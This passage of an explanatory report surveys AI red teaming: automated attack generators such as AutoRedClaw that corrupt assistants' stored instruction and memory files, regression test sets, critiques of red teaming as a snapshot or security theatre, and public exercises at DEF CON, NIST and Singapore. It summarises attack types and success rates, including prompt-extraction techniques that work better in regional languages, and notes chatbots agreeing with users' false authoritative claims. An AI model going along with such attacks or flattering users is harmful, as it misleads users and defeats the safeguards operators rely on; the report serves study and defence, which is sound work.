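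The stronger argument for keeping explanations is that they help with repairs. Mao and colleagues wrote patches that removed the conditions that enabled attacks, for instance by making an agent check authorisation before a privileged action. On one set of tasks, the patches cut the attack success rate by 41 percentage points, to 14 points below the rate with the best general-purpose filter, though about a third of the attacks still worked.

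### The price of an attack

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for what automated red teaming now costs. It tests assistants such as OpenClaw, which store their instructions, memories and skills in files and reload them in later sessions, so a corrupted file can affect an assistant's work long after the attack. For each test, the program generates an ordinary task for the assistant, an attack, the files and web pages the task requires, and a check for whether the attack succeeded, such as whether a certain file still exists. It rejects tests in which the assistant would never encounter the attack, or in which the success condition is already true before the assistant starts.

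After 1,500 generated samples, 20.1 percent of attempts to corrupt an assistant's files had succeeded. When the files were already corrupt, 46.1 percent of tests led to a harmful action. Each success cost at most $0.10 to generate, not counting the time people spend reading the results or fixing the faults.

Li and colleagues sorted the tests by nine kinds of risk and twelve attack strategies, which make 108 pairs. Without guidance, a generator tends to return to the same few pairs. The program therefore keeps a tally of successes for each pair and a summary of overused patterns, and periodically directs the generator to favour neglected pairs and avoid those patterns. Within the first 500 successes, it had covered more than 95 pairs for files that were already corrupt and more than 65 for attempts to corrupt them. A pair counts as covered after one success, so these figures show how widely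 the program searched but little about how thoroughly it searched each pair.

The same work shows how quickly fixed tests can become outdated. Attacks from AgentDojo, the collection of simulated workplaces that CAISI used in January 2025, now succeed against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 no more than 1 percent of the time. In Li and colleagues' new collection, attempts to corrupt OpenClaw's files succeeded 64.7 percent of the time with GPT-5.4 and 62.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison somewhat overstates the new tests' strength, because the program kept cases that had already worked on OpenClaw with another model.

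Some developers already test continuously. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company's strongest models continually test the containment around its training runs.

### Turning failures into a growing test set

To find out whether an old fault has come back, a developer needs the regression tests that the OWASP manual recommends, because new attacks don't show this. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners who build applications on language models and found that teams often do this testing loosely. Some kept their test cases as an informal list in a shared document, and most day-to-day checking consisted of reading a few answers to see whether they felt right. One said that a full human review was practical about once a month.

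Lee and Kahng built a system to make the process more orderly. It proposes difficult inputs for an application, and a person marks each answer as correct or incorrect. If an answer is incorrect, the person writes a reason or picks one the system suggests. The system then writes three similar inputs to check whether the reason applies beyond the first case, and proposes a change to the application's instructions. It adds every labelled case to a permanent test set. After each change, it reruns the whole set and shows the old and new answers side by side, so the person can see whether the change has broken something else. It can judge 50 cases in 3.4 seconds by running 20 checks at once.

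In a trial, 16 people each wrote moderation rules for a campus forum and a restaurant review site, using the full system for one and a plain editor for the other. They collected an average of 14 test cases in ten minutes with the full system and eight with the editor. About 52 percent of the cases from the full system exposed a failure at some point, compared with 27 percent from the editor. The final instructions written with the full system also matched the participants' own judgements better on 20 real posts, scoring 0.69 against 0.56, where 1 is perfect. The trial was short and the task was simple, but it suggests that saving failures needn't slow a team down.

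A test set built from old failures has the same weakness as other fixed tests. Srivastava and colleagues warn that developers can end up tuning a system to pass the tests they know, so the attacker has to keep looking for new faults.

### Harms missing from the judge's rules

Frequent repetition largely answers the complaint that red teaming happens once and then goes out of date, but it does much less to improve the choice of what to look for. Suppose the chain's judge has rules about allergens and food storage, and a fifteen-year-old asks the meal planner for a week of menus at 600 calories a day. The planner provides them, and the judge passes them because they contain no nuts and no old rice. Running the loop every night would produce the same result, and the attacker would learn to avoid such requests because they bring no reward.

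A more reliable judge doesn't solve this. AutoRedClaw's check of whether a file still exists leaves little room for error, but it doesn't detect other damage the assistant did along the way. More attempts help only up to a point. Perez and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly because a biased attacker rarely writes about some groups or subjects, and a larger batch is more likely to include them. But the judge can also be biased, and in their experiment the attacker, target and judge all came from the same family of models. Srivastava and colleagues similarly argue that "scale is not a remedy" for gaps in language coverage, because models learn mostly from English and automated testers built on those models have the same gaps.

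Defenders of automation reply that people can revise the judge's rules between rounds. In Lee and Kahng's system, for instance, the judge is a language model that receives the person's earlier labels as examples, and the person can overrule any of its verdicts. If a dietitian at the supermarket chain noticed the 600-calorie menus, she could mark them as harmful and explain why. The system would write similar cases for her to label, and the judge would use her labels in later rounds. Several participants in the trial said that seeing borderline examples had helped them set more detailed standards, so the process can help people develop their standards as well as apply them.

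This is a good reply for harms that somebody in the process recognises. The dietitian has to see the menus first, and that depends on which inputs the system proposes and which answers it shows her. The outcome also depends on who revises the rules. Lee and Kahng's participants were students with some background in AI, recruited through university mailing lists in South Korea. The parent of an allergic child, or someone recovering from an eating disorder, might write different rules for a meal planner, but the process has no step for asking them.

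## The case that red teaming reduces safety to a one-off technical exercise

Expert teams and automated attackers both look for inputs that make an existing system fail. Critics argue that this covers only a small part of safety, and that companies and governments treat it as much more. They make five complaints. A test captures a system at one moment, but the system keeps changing. It examines the model but not the setting in which people use it. Its purpose is often vague. Nobody is obliged to act on the findings. Announcing a test reassures the public whether or not the test found much.

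Much of this criticism comes from a small group. Researchers from Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a nonprofit that helped host the 2023 contest at DEF CON, co-wrote several of the main works. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* has three authors, two of whom also belong to ARVA. These critics know the practice well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers.

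### Six exercises and 104 papers

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), by a separate group at Carnegie Mellon University, provides the most systematic evidence. It compares public reports of six red-teaming exercises and surveys 104 research papers. Five of the exercises each tested one company's system: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, and Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2. The sixth, the DEF CON contest, covered models from several developers.

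The six exercises were all called red teaming but differed widely in their goals, access, length and reporting. Anthropic tested Claude 2 for risks to national security, while other developers looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some experts tested versions without safeguards, but most testers had the same kind of access as a paying customer. Crowdworkers and contest visitors had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, whereas two of the developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. Developers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases, and none gave the full cost.

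Every exercise found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. By itself, this is weak evidence against red teaming, because a developer can reasonably release a model after repairing it, and a model that a developer had quietly abandoned would be unlikely to appear in a public report. The lack of detail about repairs is more troubling, because Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether developers had dealt with the risks.

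### A snapshot of a changing system

Four of the six exercises had a single round. The developers of GPT-4 and Bing Chat used early results to decide what to test next, so even in 2023 red teaming was not always a one-off exercise.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the reasons for testing only once. The researchers held semi-structured interviews with 26 people and observed three public events. Nine interviewees worked in industry, and the rest included academics, people with government experience, hired testers and community college students. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, so the sample is not representative. Most of the interviews date from 2023.

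Most of the practitioners thought red teaming worked best shortly before release, after other checks. One, whom the researchers call Jasmine, said her team did it only for major releases because repeating it for every change of settings would have been very expensive and slowed down experiments.

Cheap automated attacks have since removed much of that obstacle, and Microsoft and OpenAI both describe repeated testing. But repetition does not answer a complaint from David, an academic who audits algorithms. He pointed out that testers try as many things as possible, while nobody uses a product that way in daily life. An image generator that draws every nurse as a white woman does little damage if nobody asks it for nurses, but a great deal if a hospital uses it for recruitment posters. David therefore wanted an imaginative exercise before release and a study of real users afterwards, which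 repeated testing would not provide.

The world around a system can also change while the system stays the same. Majumdar and colleagues warn that performance usually declines as real conditions move away from those a developer assumed. Suppose a manufacturer starts using peanut oil in a sauce that the supermarket's meal planner often recommends. If nobody updates the ingredient list, the planner will give the same answer as last month, and its answer will still pass the nightly tests even though it is now dangerous for people with peanut allergies.

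Fixes can also cause new failures. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. Observers generally blamed a hidden step that Google had introduced to counter bias, which added words about diversity to users' requests. A red team that stopped after finding the original bias would have missed the effect of the fix.

The criticism that red teaming is only a snapshot is therefore out of date for the best-equipped developers, but it remains a sound warning about the limits of testing before release, however often a developer repeats the tests.

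### The model and its surroundings

Majumdar and colleagues say that current red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect the way models, users and institutions affect one another. Singh and colleagues discuss a Canadian case that shows what this focus can miss. Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot suggested he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking, which the airline's rules did not allow. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation.

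The Air Canada chatbot's answer to Moffatt was wrong only because it contradicted the airline's refund policy, so a tester with the model but not the policy could not have recognised the failure. Moffatt was not attacking the chatbot, and the answer was neither offensive nor dangerous to read. Air Canada argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

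From cases like this, Singh and colleagues develop the idea of a "reasonable expectation of safety", modelled on the legal idea of a reasonable expectation of privacy. It depends on whether the person showed that they expected the system to be safe, for example by using it as its rules intended, and whether the public would regard that expectation as reasonable. Singh and colleagues think the second question needs public discussion and that institutions cannot answer it alone.

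Some of the strongest support for this criticism comes from advocates of red teaming. Sinha and colleagues, who want AI red teams to adopt the discipline of computer security, accept that the field has focused too much on models and neglected realistic adversaries. Jailbreak researchers, for instance, often don't check whether an attacker could find the same material with a web search. Sinha and colleagues conclude that teams should test whole systems and start with a threat model. Some teams already work this way. Microsoft's, for example, found an outdated component in a video product.

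This reply covers the software around the model, but only part of the human setting. A security team could find a way into the meal planner's database without learning that parents had stopped reading food labels because they trusted the planner. Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a Data & Society policy brief. They say red teaming works well for specific vulnerabilities in a technical system, but cannot effectively assess or reduce the harm that arises once people use the system in their lives.

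### Critical thinking from start to finish

Majumdar and colleagues want to extend red teaming to cover that gap. Their "micro-level" red teaming is the familiar attack on a model. "Macro-level" red teaming examines a whole project in seven stages, and managers, lawyers and other non-technical staff take part. For the meal planner, it might involve questions like these:

| Stage | A question for the supermarket chain |
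|---|---|
| Inception | Do customers need a chatbot, or would a list of cheap recipes do? |
| Design | Will parents rely on the planner so much that they stop checking labels? |
| Data | Which customers' home cooking is missing from the recipe database? |
| Development | Could someone tamper with the outside software that the planner uses? |
| Deployment | If an update fails, can the planner still offer a safe basic service? |
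| Maintenance | Would the chain notice if the advice slowly got worse? |
| Retirement | Who deletes the health data, and will families assume that the next planner knows their allergies? |

The first question is hardest to ask once a product is finished, because the company has already spent its money and announced a launch date. Majumdar and colleagues would also look at slower effects that don't show up in any single bad answer, such as changes in users' habits and in people's jobs.

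The proposal has drawbacks that its proponents partly acknowledge. It requires cooperation between departments that may never have worked together, and tools that do not yet exist. It also assumes that methods from computer security will transfer to AI, whose behaviour is less predictable. It offers a framework and recommendations, but no trial comparing projects that used the seven stages with projects that did not.

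The proposal also makes the term "red teaming" even broader. Many companies already have product managers, privacy lawyers and maintenance engineers who ask some of the questions in the table. Calling their work red teaming might encourage them to think more critically, but it would make a company's claim to have red-teamed its product still harder to interpret. The proposal is valuable because it has somebody ask the questions early, whatever the company calls the job.

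### What counts as finding something

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues objected that the definition left out nearly everything a regulator would need to know, including which flaws matter, who should look for them, and what should happen when they are found. They also read the public comments on red teaming sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and found that even companies with red-teaming experience had asked for more concrete guidance.

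The problem has persisted since the order ended. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which proposes public red teaming, says the field still "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation", though it identifies a shared aim of covering as many potential harms as possible. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automated red teaming has become hard to distinguish from benchmarking. Because the term "red teaming" had become so broad, the paper limits its detailed argument to jailbreaking.

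A vague purpose can distort what testers find. Feffer and colleagues report that developers often gave broad instructions, hoping for varied results, but that some testers with little time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce.

They also sorted the 104 papers by whether people would agree that the risks studied were harmful. "Dissentive" risks are those whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, while "consentive" risks are those almost everyone would want to prevent, such as leaking private data. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive ones, 14 with both and two with neither. The researchers thought the field put too much effort into behaviour that may be acceptable in some contexts and too little into behaviour that is never acceptable.

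The count is useful, but the conclusion is open to challenge. People can disagree about the exact limits of hate speech and still suffer badly from it. The researchers also classify bomb-making instructions as dissentive because similar information appears in encyclopedias and novels, which many developers would not accept. They do describe the two groups as ends of a spectrum.

Friedler and colleagues conclude from the same difference that red teaming works better when everyone can agree that the tester has found a flaw. At DEF CON, one task was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. More than a thousand entries succeeded, and judging them required no theory of fairness. By contrast, a team that tests whether a model is "fair" without a precise and widely accepted definition will probably argue about its own results.

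Precise goals make testers less likely to find unexpected harms. The DEF CON organisers fixed 21 tasks in advance, so according to Friedler and colleagues the contest could not uncover harms that nobody had foreseen. Paras, who does red teaming for a technology company, told Singh and colleagues that testers with a list of known problems tend to rely on it even when they are free to look for others. Someone also has to choose what goes on the list, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues find that current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, that help with regulatory compliance, or that have already caused a public controversy.

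An open-ended search is therefore a fault only when a company reports the result as if the search had a defined scope. Feffer and colleagues propose a bank of questions to prevent this. Before an exercise, the team would state which version it is testing, which weakness it is looking for and how much risk is acceptable. During the exercise, it would record who took part and what resources and instructions they had. Afterwards, it would say who will see the report, who is in charge of repairs and how to tell whether they worked. The researchers present the questions as a starting point and had not yet evaluated them.

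### Findings without consequences

Will Pearce, a security specialist, told Singh and colleagues that red teaming can be "kind of a waste of time" when developers have no process for using the results. Developers told David, a tester, that they might use his group's prompts to update their safety filters, and a change to the content policy also seemed possible, but he never learned whether either happened. The researchers found that companies rarely told hired testers what they had done about a problem.

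Majumdar and colleagues say that without a way to track, prioritise and check repairs, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". Feffer and colleagues argue that employees may never recommend blocking a release because doing so conflicts with their employer's interests, while outsiders may recommend it but usually have no power to enforce it.

Delays can have reasons other than neglect. Paras said that a company cannot base a policy on one strange answer, because colleagues will reasonably object. It first has to find more examples, see whether they form a pattern and measure how often it occurs. Other interviewees said that a weakness in a model seldom has a permanent fix, so the remedy may be a change to the software around it. Even if the people who train a model understand a problem, they may not control how customers use the model. Jasmine said that she could change a model's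 data and training goals but had no say in where a customer used it.

OpenAI's repairs to DALL-E 2 and GPT-4o show that developers sometimes act on what testers find. The complaint is right in a narrower sense, because a red-team exercise creates no duty to repair anything. That duty has to come from a contract, a company rule or a law. Friedler and colleagues therefore want organisations to set aside staff and money for repairs before testing begins. An audit would have the same weakness if everyone were free to ignore its recommendations, so this is a reason to strengthen the arrangements around red teaming rather than to prefer another kind of test.

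### Is it security theatre?

Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Feffer and colleagues apply the phrase to AI more cautiously than their paper's subtitle, *Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, might suggest. They say that calling red teaming, as defined in public documents, a cure for every possible risk "verges on" security theatre. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private. In all six cases they studied, red teaming uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

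That last finding makes it hard to call the testing itself theatre, though the word fits some of the announcements better. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become "an approval-stamping process", in which a company says that it has tested a model but not what it found or fixed. Even a report of no serious problems would mean little without more detail because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a lack of identified risks does not mean that the risks are low, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources.

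Paras said that red teaming gets so much attention because anyone can understand a shocking answer, while few can follow an explanation of why a model produced it. He also said that fear of public embarrassment in the first week after a launch drives much of the spending on pre-release tests. This fear can lead to serious testing, but it favours looking for failures that would look bad in a screenshot over those that emerge slowly.

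It is less certain whether the announcements reassure the public. Feffer and colleagues conclude from their review that public talk of red teaming does more to calm regulators and other worried parties than to offer a concrete solution, but they reviewed documents and did not measure public opinion. Researchers could test the effect by showing people a company's safety statement with and without a mention of red teaming and asking how far they trusted the product. None of these critics ran such a test, so this remains the least well supported of the five complaints.

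### A companion or a substitute

The critics conclude from these complaints either that red teaming needs to work alongside other safeguards or, more strongly, that it displaces those safeguards because companies and governments treat it as a replacement.

Friedler and colleagues make the clearest moderate case, arguing that red teaming should accompany external audits, public consultation and impact assessments, which examine how a system might affect people. They say it cannot replace these or other forms of public oversight, and that nobody should treat it as a seal of approval. Majumdar and colleagues likewise call it a small part of a larger set of tools, and Singh and colleagues call testing finished systems valuable but too narrow. Feffer and colleagues also recommend using it with audits and impact assessments, since it cannot address problems such as the environmental harm AI causes.

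The essay *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, 2023), published a week after the DEF CON contest, comes closest to making the strong claim. It warns that the hype around red teaming "risks ignoring" other crucial protections. The White House had just reached an agreement with seven AI companies that listed red teaming as the first accountability measure. Yet the White House's own *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The essay argues that red teaming can serve only the first.

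Testers can find leaks of private data and insulting stereotypes, so that claim is too strict if it means that red teaming contributes nothing to the others. But the claim is right that finding a discriminatory answer does not give a rejected job applicant an explanation, a human reviewer or a legal remedy. Even this essay calls red teaming "a step in the right direction" and asks what place it should have among other measures.

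None of these works shows that red teaming has displaced better safeguards. That would require an example of a company or government that dropped or postponed a better safeguard because it had red teaming. The six cases offer slight evidence against displacement, since the developers also evaluated every model by other methods, such as benchmarks and human ratings. But those were technical tests too, so they don't show whether red teaming has displaced audits or public consultation.

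Paras gave the practitioners' reply: "Nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe." He compared red teaming to a rapid antigen test for COVID-19, where a positive result probably means you have the disease but a negative result is weak evidence that you don't. Proof of safety, if a company can get it at all, has to come from the measurement done after red teaming. Red teaming is meant only to find faults, so its failure to protect jobs or privacy does not refute it.

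This is a good defence of the method against the strong claim, but anyone who makes it accepts the moderate one. If finding no faults proves little, a company that relies on red teaming alone has no good reason to tell customers that its product is safe. The critics and the more careful practitioners agree on that, and they mainly object to officials and marketing departments who present red teaming as a guarantee that few faults remain.

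## The case for public and community red teaming

Advocates of public red teaming want people outside the developer and its contractors to do some of the testing. They argue that outsiders know things about local life that developers don't, and that a large, varied group will find a wider range of failures. They also think that people who take part learn how far to trust AI. They believe the public deserves a say in what counts as harm, and many want the outside testers to help define it.

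### What outsiders might notice

Suppose a Muslim family asks a supermarket's AI meal planner for a Ramadan menu and mentions that the grandfather has diabetes. The planner puts nearly all the day's sugar into the meal after sunset. The chain's dietitian would recognise the danger, but only if somebody thought to request such a menu during testing. A family that plans these meals every year would think to request one straight away.

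Luke, an AI governance specialist whom Singh and colleagues interviewed, wanted community college students to take part in public red teaming events because he thought they would test how a model performs in particular jobs and places. Each college has its own local industries and problems, and he imagined one whose students were loggers and metalworkers living on a deteriorating coast.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues that in-house testers may know too much about the system, come from too few backgrounds, and prefer the developer's categories of harm to those users would name. It adds that the standard lists of AI risks are too general for most exercises, because norms and values differ from place to place. For example, a tester in Hanoi can't tell from the word "bias" which prejudices to look for.

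Public red teaming may educate participants even if they find nothing new. Gavin, another interviewee, said that people at public events discover they can make a model say anything they want, and start to wonder whether they should trust it. A customer who has seen the meal planner give a made-up storage time may check the packet next time, even if the chain never changes the planner.

### Improving a system or debating its use

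Public feedback can be instrumental or deliberative. Instrumental feedback is used to improve a system, as when a customer reports the cashew suggestion and the chain extends its allergen filter. Deliberative feedback is public discussion of whether and how to use a system, and who should control it. For example, parents who hear about the cashew suggestion might ask why a supermarket keeps records of their children's allergies at all.

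Instrumental feedback reduces a broad worry to something an engineer can use, such as a labelled example or a failure rate. Deliberative feedback starts from one bad answer and widens the discussion to priorities and responsibility. The same event can produce both, but if organizers collect only labelled examples, they have nowhere to record the parents' question.

People disagreed over how much the public should decide long before AI. In the 1920s the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* and *The Phantom Public* that modern life had become too complicated for citizens to form a useful opinion on every issue. He wanted experts to govern and the public to support one side or another through votes, strikes or boycotts. The philosopher John Dewey agreed that experts should establish the facts, but not that they should set policy. He argued that a few would rule in their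 own interest unless ordinary people could tell the experts what they needed. In his view, people didn't have to do the research themselves, as long as they could judge what it meant for their common concerns. Samantha, who helped organise a public red-teaming event, sounded closer to Lippmann when she told Singh and colleagues that people don't care how AI is designed and "just want to be protected". Dewey's argument implies that someone would still have to ask people what they want protection from.

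### The crowd at DEF CON

The largest of these events was the DEF CON contest, held in Las Vegas in August 2023. AI Village, a group that runs AI events at the conference, organised it with two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the developers of the models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Mislove (2023), an official at the White House science office, explained in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the office helped to design the contest. The organisers matched each of the 21 tasks to the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

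Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. They submitted 6,384 of these as successes, and the graders accepted 2,702.

Participants favored some tasks over others. They held 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number and 1,668 about getting a model to do sums wrong. Only 275 concerned false information about citizens' rights, such as how to vote or file taxes, and 191 concerned overcorrection, where a model treats a minority group inconsistently in an effort to be fair. Success was harder to prove on these last two tasks, because a false claim about rights had to be checkable on Wikipedia, and showing overcorrection meant comparing the model's answers about two groups. Inviting more people therefore doesn't guarantee wider coverage, particularly when they are competing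 for points.

ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports success rates of 76 percent for producing faulty maths, 61 percent for false geography and 45 percent for legal misinformation. Participants were trying to cause these errors, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

The contest suggested that ordinary users could cause some failures by accident. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the main findings of the organisers' report, says the most successful approaches were hard to distinguish from normal requests. A user who spoke with authority about a subject could get a model to agree with a false statement, and people often reveal their opinions when they chat. The models seldom made an aggressive conversation worse.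 They usually matched the user's level of harmfulness and in a few cases calmed things down.

These findings describe chatbots in general and can't be used to rank individual models. The data did not identify which developer's model gave each answer, and some developers supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied complete systems with extra safeguards. Two of the eight companies, Cohere and Google, also had employees among the report's writers, although the organisers describe the analysis as independent. The results came out almost eight months after the contest, on 3 April 2024, the same day as Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024), so they were slow to help anyone who wanted to know whether a current product was safe.

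The organisers saw a weakness in asking people for single bad answers. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* says such examples can show a developer where to look but are not a proper evaluation. In August 2024 the group told a room of hackers that they would fail to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. This time participants had to write reports backed by evaluations. The vendor would accept or reject each report, and independent experts would help settle disputes. *To Err is AI* (2024) records 495 participants and 200 reports.

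### Recruiting from a whole country

Conferences attract people who already care about computers. The pilot of Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tried to reach a wider group. Humane Intelligence ran the public exercise online in September and October 2024, and any adult living in the United States could enrol. The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers, and 457 people joined.

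They tested three language models in three scenarios. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, looked for factual errors and nonsensical itineraries from a travel adviser, and tried to make a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The spoiler scenario shows why the setting matters, since a plot summary is harmless from a chatbot that helps students with essays but is a failure from a guide that is supposed to keep the ending secret.

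The 30 highest scorers were the testers in a second exercise, at the CAMLIS conference on machine learning and security from 24 to 26 October 2024. Humane Intelligence organised it with a US government body that it does not name. The exercise tested AI office software from four companies that had applied to take part, including a program that makes videos from text. Two teams looked for six kinds of harm taken from NIST's list of generative AI risks. They also assessed whether the list was useful to testers, and could criticise its definitions.

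*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* develops these pilots into a general scheme. A public body recruits testers from across a country or region, a nonprofit helps run the exercise, and developers submit their products. This is meant to close what the paper calls a "responsibility gap". Most people able to run large tests work for the AI laboratories, while companies that build on the laboratories' models may assume those models are safe. The supermarket chain, which rents its model, is in this position. A smaller chain might not be able to afford even two outside testers, and a public exercise could help it.

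The proposal is attractive, but there is little evidence for it. Several of its proponents work for Humane Intelligence, which ran the exercises. The paper describes their design but gives no success rates for ARIA or CAMLIS, and it doesn't compare the public's findings with those of an in-house team. It shows that a government can organise such an exercise, but not that the exercise finds harms specialists would miss.

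### Local knowledge put to the test

The best evidence for the value of local knowledge comes from Singapore. In late 2024, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence tested four models for cultural bias with partner institutes in nine Asian countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that the 54 people who came to Singapore were mainly experts in subjects such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, who were not expected to know much about AI testing.

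Before the testing, these participants met in two online workshops, gave examples of bias from their own countries and voted on which kinds mattered most. The organisers started the discussion with categories from a benchmark written for the United States. Indian participants put caste first, though caste was not one of those categories. South Koreans chose physical appearance as one of their three priorities. Vietnamese participants chose age, but pointed out that prejudice in Vietnam tends to be against the young, because people regard their elders as wiser.

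The participants then played ordinary users, in English and in their own languages. They flagged 2,209 answers, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. A tester writing in Hindi described a neighbour's food as smelly and asked which part of India the neighbour came from, and the model answered "Uttar Pradesh". An annotator unfamiliar with India might have missed the bias in that answer. In an online follow-up that December, 308 people from seven countries flagged another 3,104 answers, and annotators accepted 1,887.

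Some of the headline figures are hard to interpret. Participants needed only one prompt for 86.1 percent of the accepted cases from the in-person event, but they earned three points for a success with one prompt and one point for a success with three. IMDA chose this scoring because it wanted short examples for a future benchmark. Regional languages accounted for 69.4 percent of the accepted cases, which may reflect the testers' fluency as well as weaker safeguards. However, the scoring also gave bonus points for covering more kinds of bias, which addressed the uneven effort seen at DEF CON.

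Local knowledge did not settle every argument about harm. When a tester asked the model to help a man from Bihar find a partner, it suggested cities in Bihar. The tester flagged this as too narrow, but IMDA thought many people in India would reasonably want a partner from their own region. Annotators disliked having to label such answers either harmful or not harmful. The share of flagged answers they accepted varied widely between countries and languages.

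Singapore held a second challenge, on leaks of private data, from 19 to 21 January 2026. IMDA (2026) reports that more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications, first in English and then in a regional language. IMDA sorted the attacks into four types. Attacks that exploit the way a model breaks text into pieces succeeded 52.5 percent of the time in regional languages and 21.6 percent in English. Attacks that rely on hidden intent and differences between languages succeeded 58.9 percent of the time in regional languages and 48.2 percent in English. Attacks that play on manners and social authority worked less often in regional languages, at 26.3 percent, than in English, at 37.6 percent. The fourth type showed almost no difference.

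Protection was therefore weaker in regional languages for some attacks but not all. Techniques that worked in Vietnamese did not produce comparable results in other regional languages such as Malay, which is a reason to test each language separately. But the event was much less public than the earlier ones. Each partner institute nominated five people, including AI researchers and security specialists, and the organisers decided in advance what would count as a failure.

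Two American projects used outside knowledge in other ways. Adversarial Nibbler, which began in July 2023, asked the public to find harmless-looking requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures, and to describe the harm. Singh and colleagues say that it led to an open red-teaming method. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, run by the news organisation Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, invited state and local election officials, researchers and journalists to compare five models' answers to the same election questions. The participants rated each answer for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. An election official can spot a wrong local deadline that most voters and most AI developers would accept.

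### Collaboration in Greenwood

More than 60 residents of Greenwood, a historic Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, took part in the 2023 DEF CON contest. SeedAI and Black Tech Street, a local group, held an event in Greenwood itself on 22 and 23 February 2024. The Black Wall Street Times (2024) reported beforehand that Black Tech Street's founder, Tyrance Billingsley II, wanted to expose the Black community to AI "at scale" and to bring in residents with little experience of it.

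The organisers called the event "purple teaming", meaning that attackers (red) and defenders (blue) collaborate instead of competing. Participants looked for failures but also tried the models on tasks from their own lives. In one task, they used a language model to plan a business launch, including finances, marketing and product development. A participant could learn that the model was useful and also that its sales forecast had no basis.

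Greenwood came closest to deliberative feedback because a community group helped set the aims and participants could raise their own plans and worries. This also makes the event harder to evaluate, since a count of successful attacks would be a poor measure of whether residents understood AI better or had more influence over it. SeedAI planned further events in Chicago, Cleveland and Houston to reach communities that tend to miss out on new technology at first.

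Greenwood has since gained a centre for AI training and business support, funded with $10.6 million of federal money and run by Black Tech Street with Microsoft and SeedAI, according to the Oklahoma Department of Commerce's *Microsoft and Black Tech Street Launch Greenwood Cyber AI Lab in Tulsa*. The department doesn't attribute the centre to the 2024 event, but the organisations that worked together on the event now work together there.

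### Who set the aims and what came of them

The table compares the exercises on three points, as their organisers and the researchers who studied them describe them.

| Exercise | Who set the aims | What participants got | Recorded effect on a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | Organisers, with White House advice | Experience with the models; travel for 220 students; a graphics card for each of three winners | Data for the developers; no specific repair reported |
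| Adversarial Nibbler | Organisers | No reward reported | A testing method; no specific repair reported |
| AI Democracy Projects | Proof News and its academic partner | No reward reported | None reported |
| Greenwood | Black Tech Street and SeedAI | Practice with AI on their own projects | None reported |
| DEF CON 2024 | AI Village | Shares of $7,400 in bounties | Developer's panel ruled on changes to OLMo's documentation |
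| NIST ARIA pilot | NIST | A place at CAMLIS for the top 30 | None reported |
| CAMLIS 2024 | Humane Intelligence and a government partner | A chance to assess NIST's list of risks | None reported |
| Singapore 2024 | IMDA and Humane Intelligence; participants ranked the biases | Training and a vote on priorities | Data for a planned benchmark; no specific repair reported |
| Singapore 2026 | IMDA | Training and token prizes | None reported; the applications were simulations |

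Developers may have made repairs without announcing them. Mislove wrote that the companies at DEF CON would receive the data "so they can improve their LLMs". But the clearest recorded consequence comes from the 2024 contest, where the developer had agreed in advance to rule on each report. The panel's decisions there concerned the information for users in OLMo's documentation, and revising that is a smaller change than retraining the model.

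### One-off events

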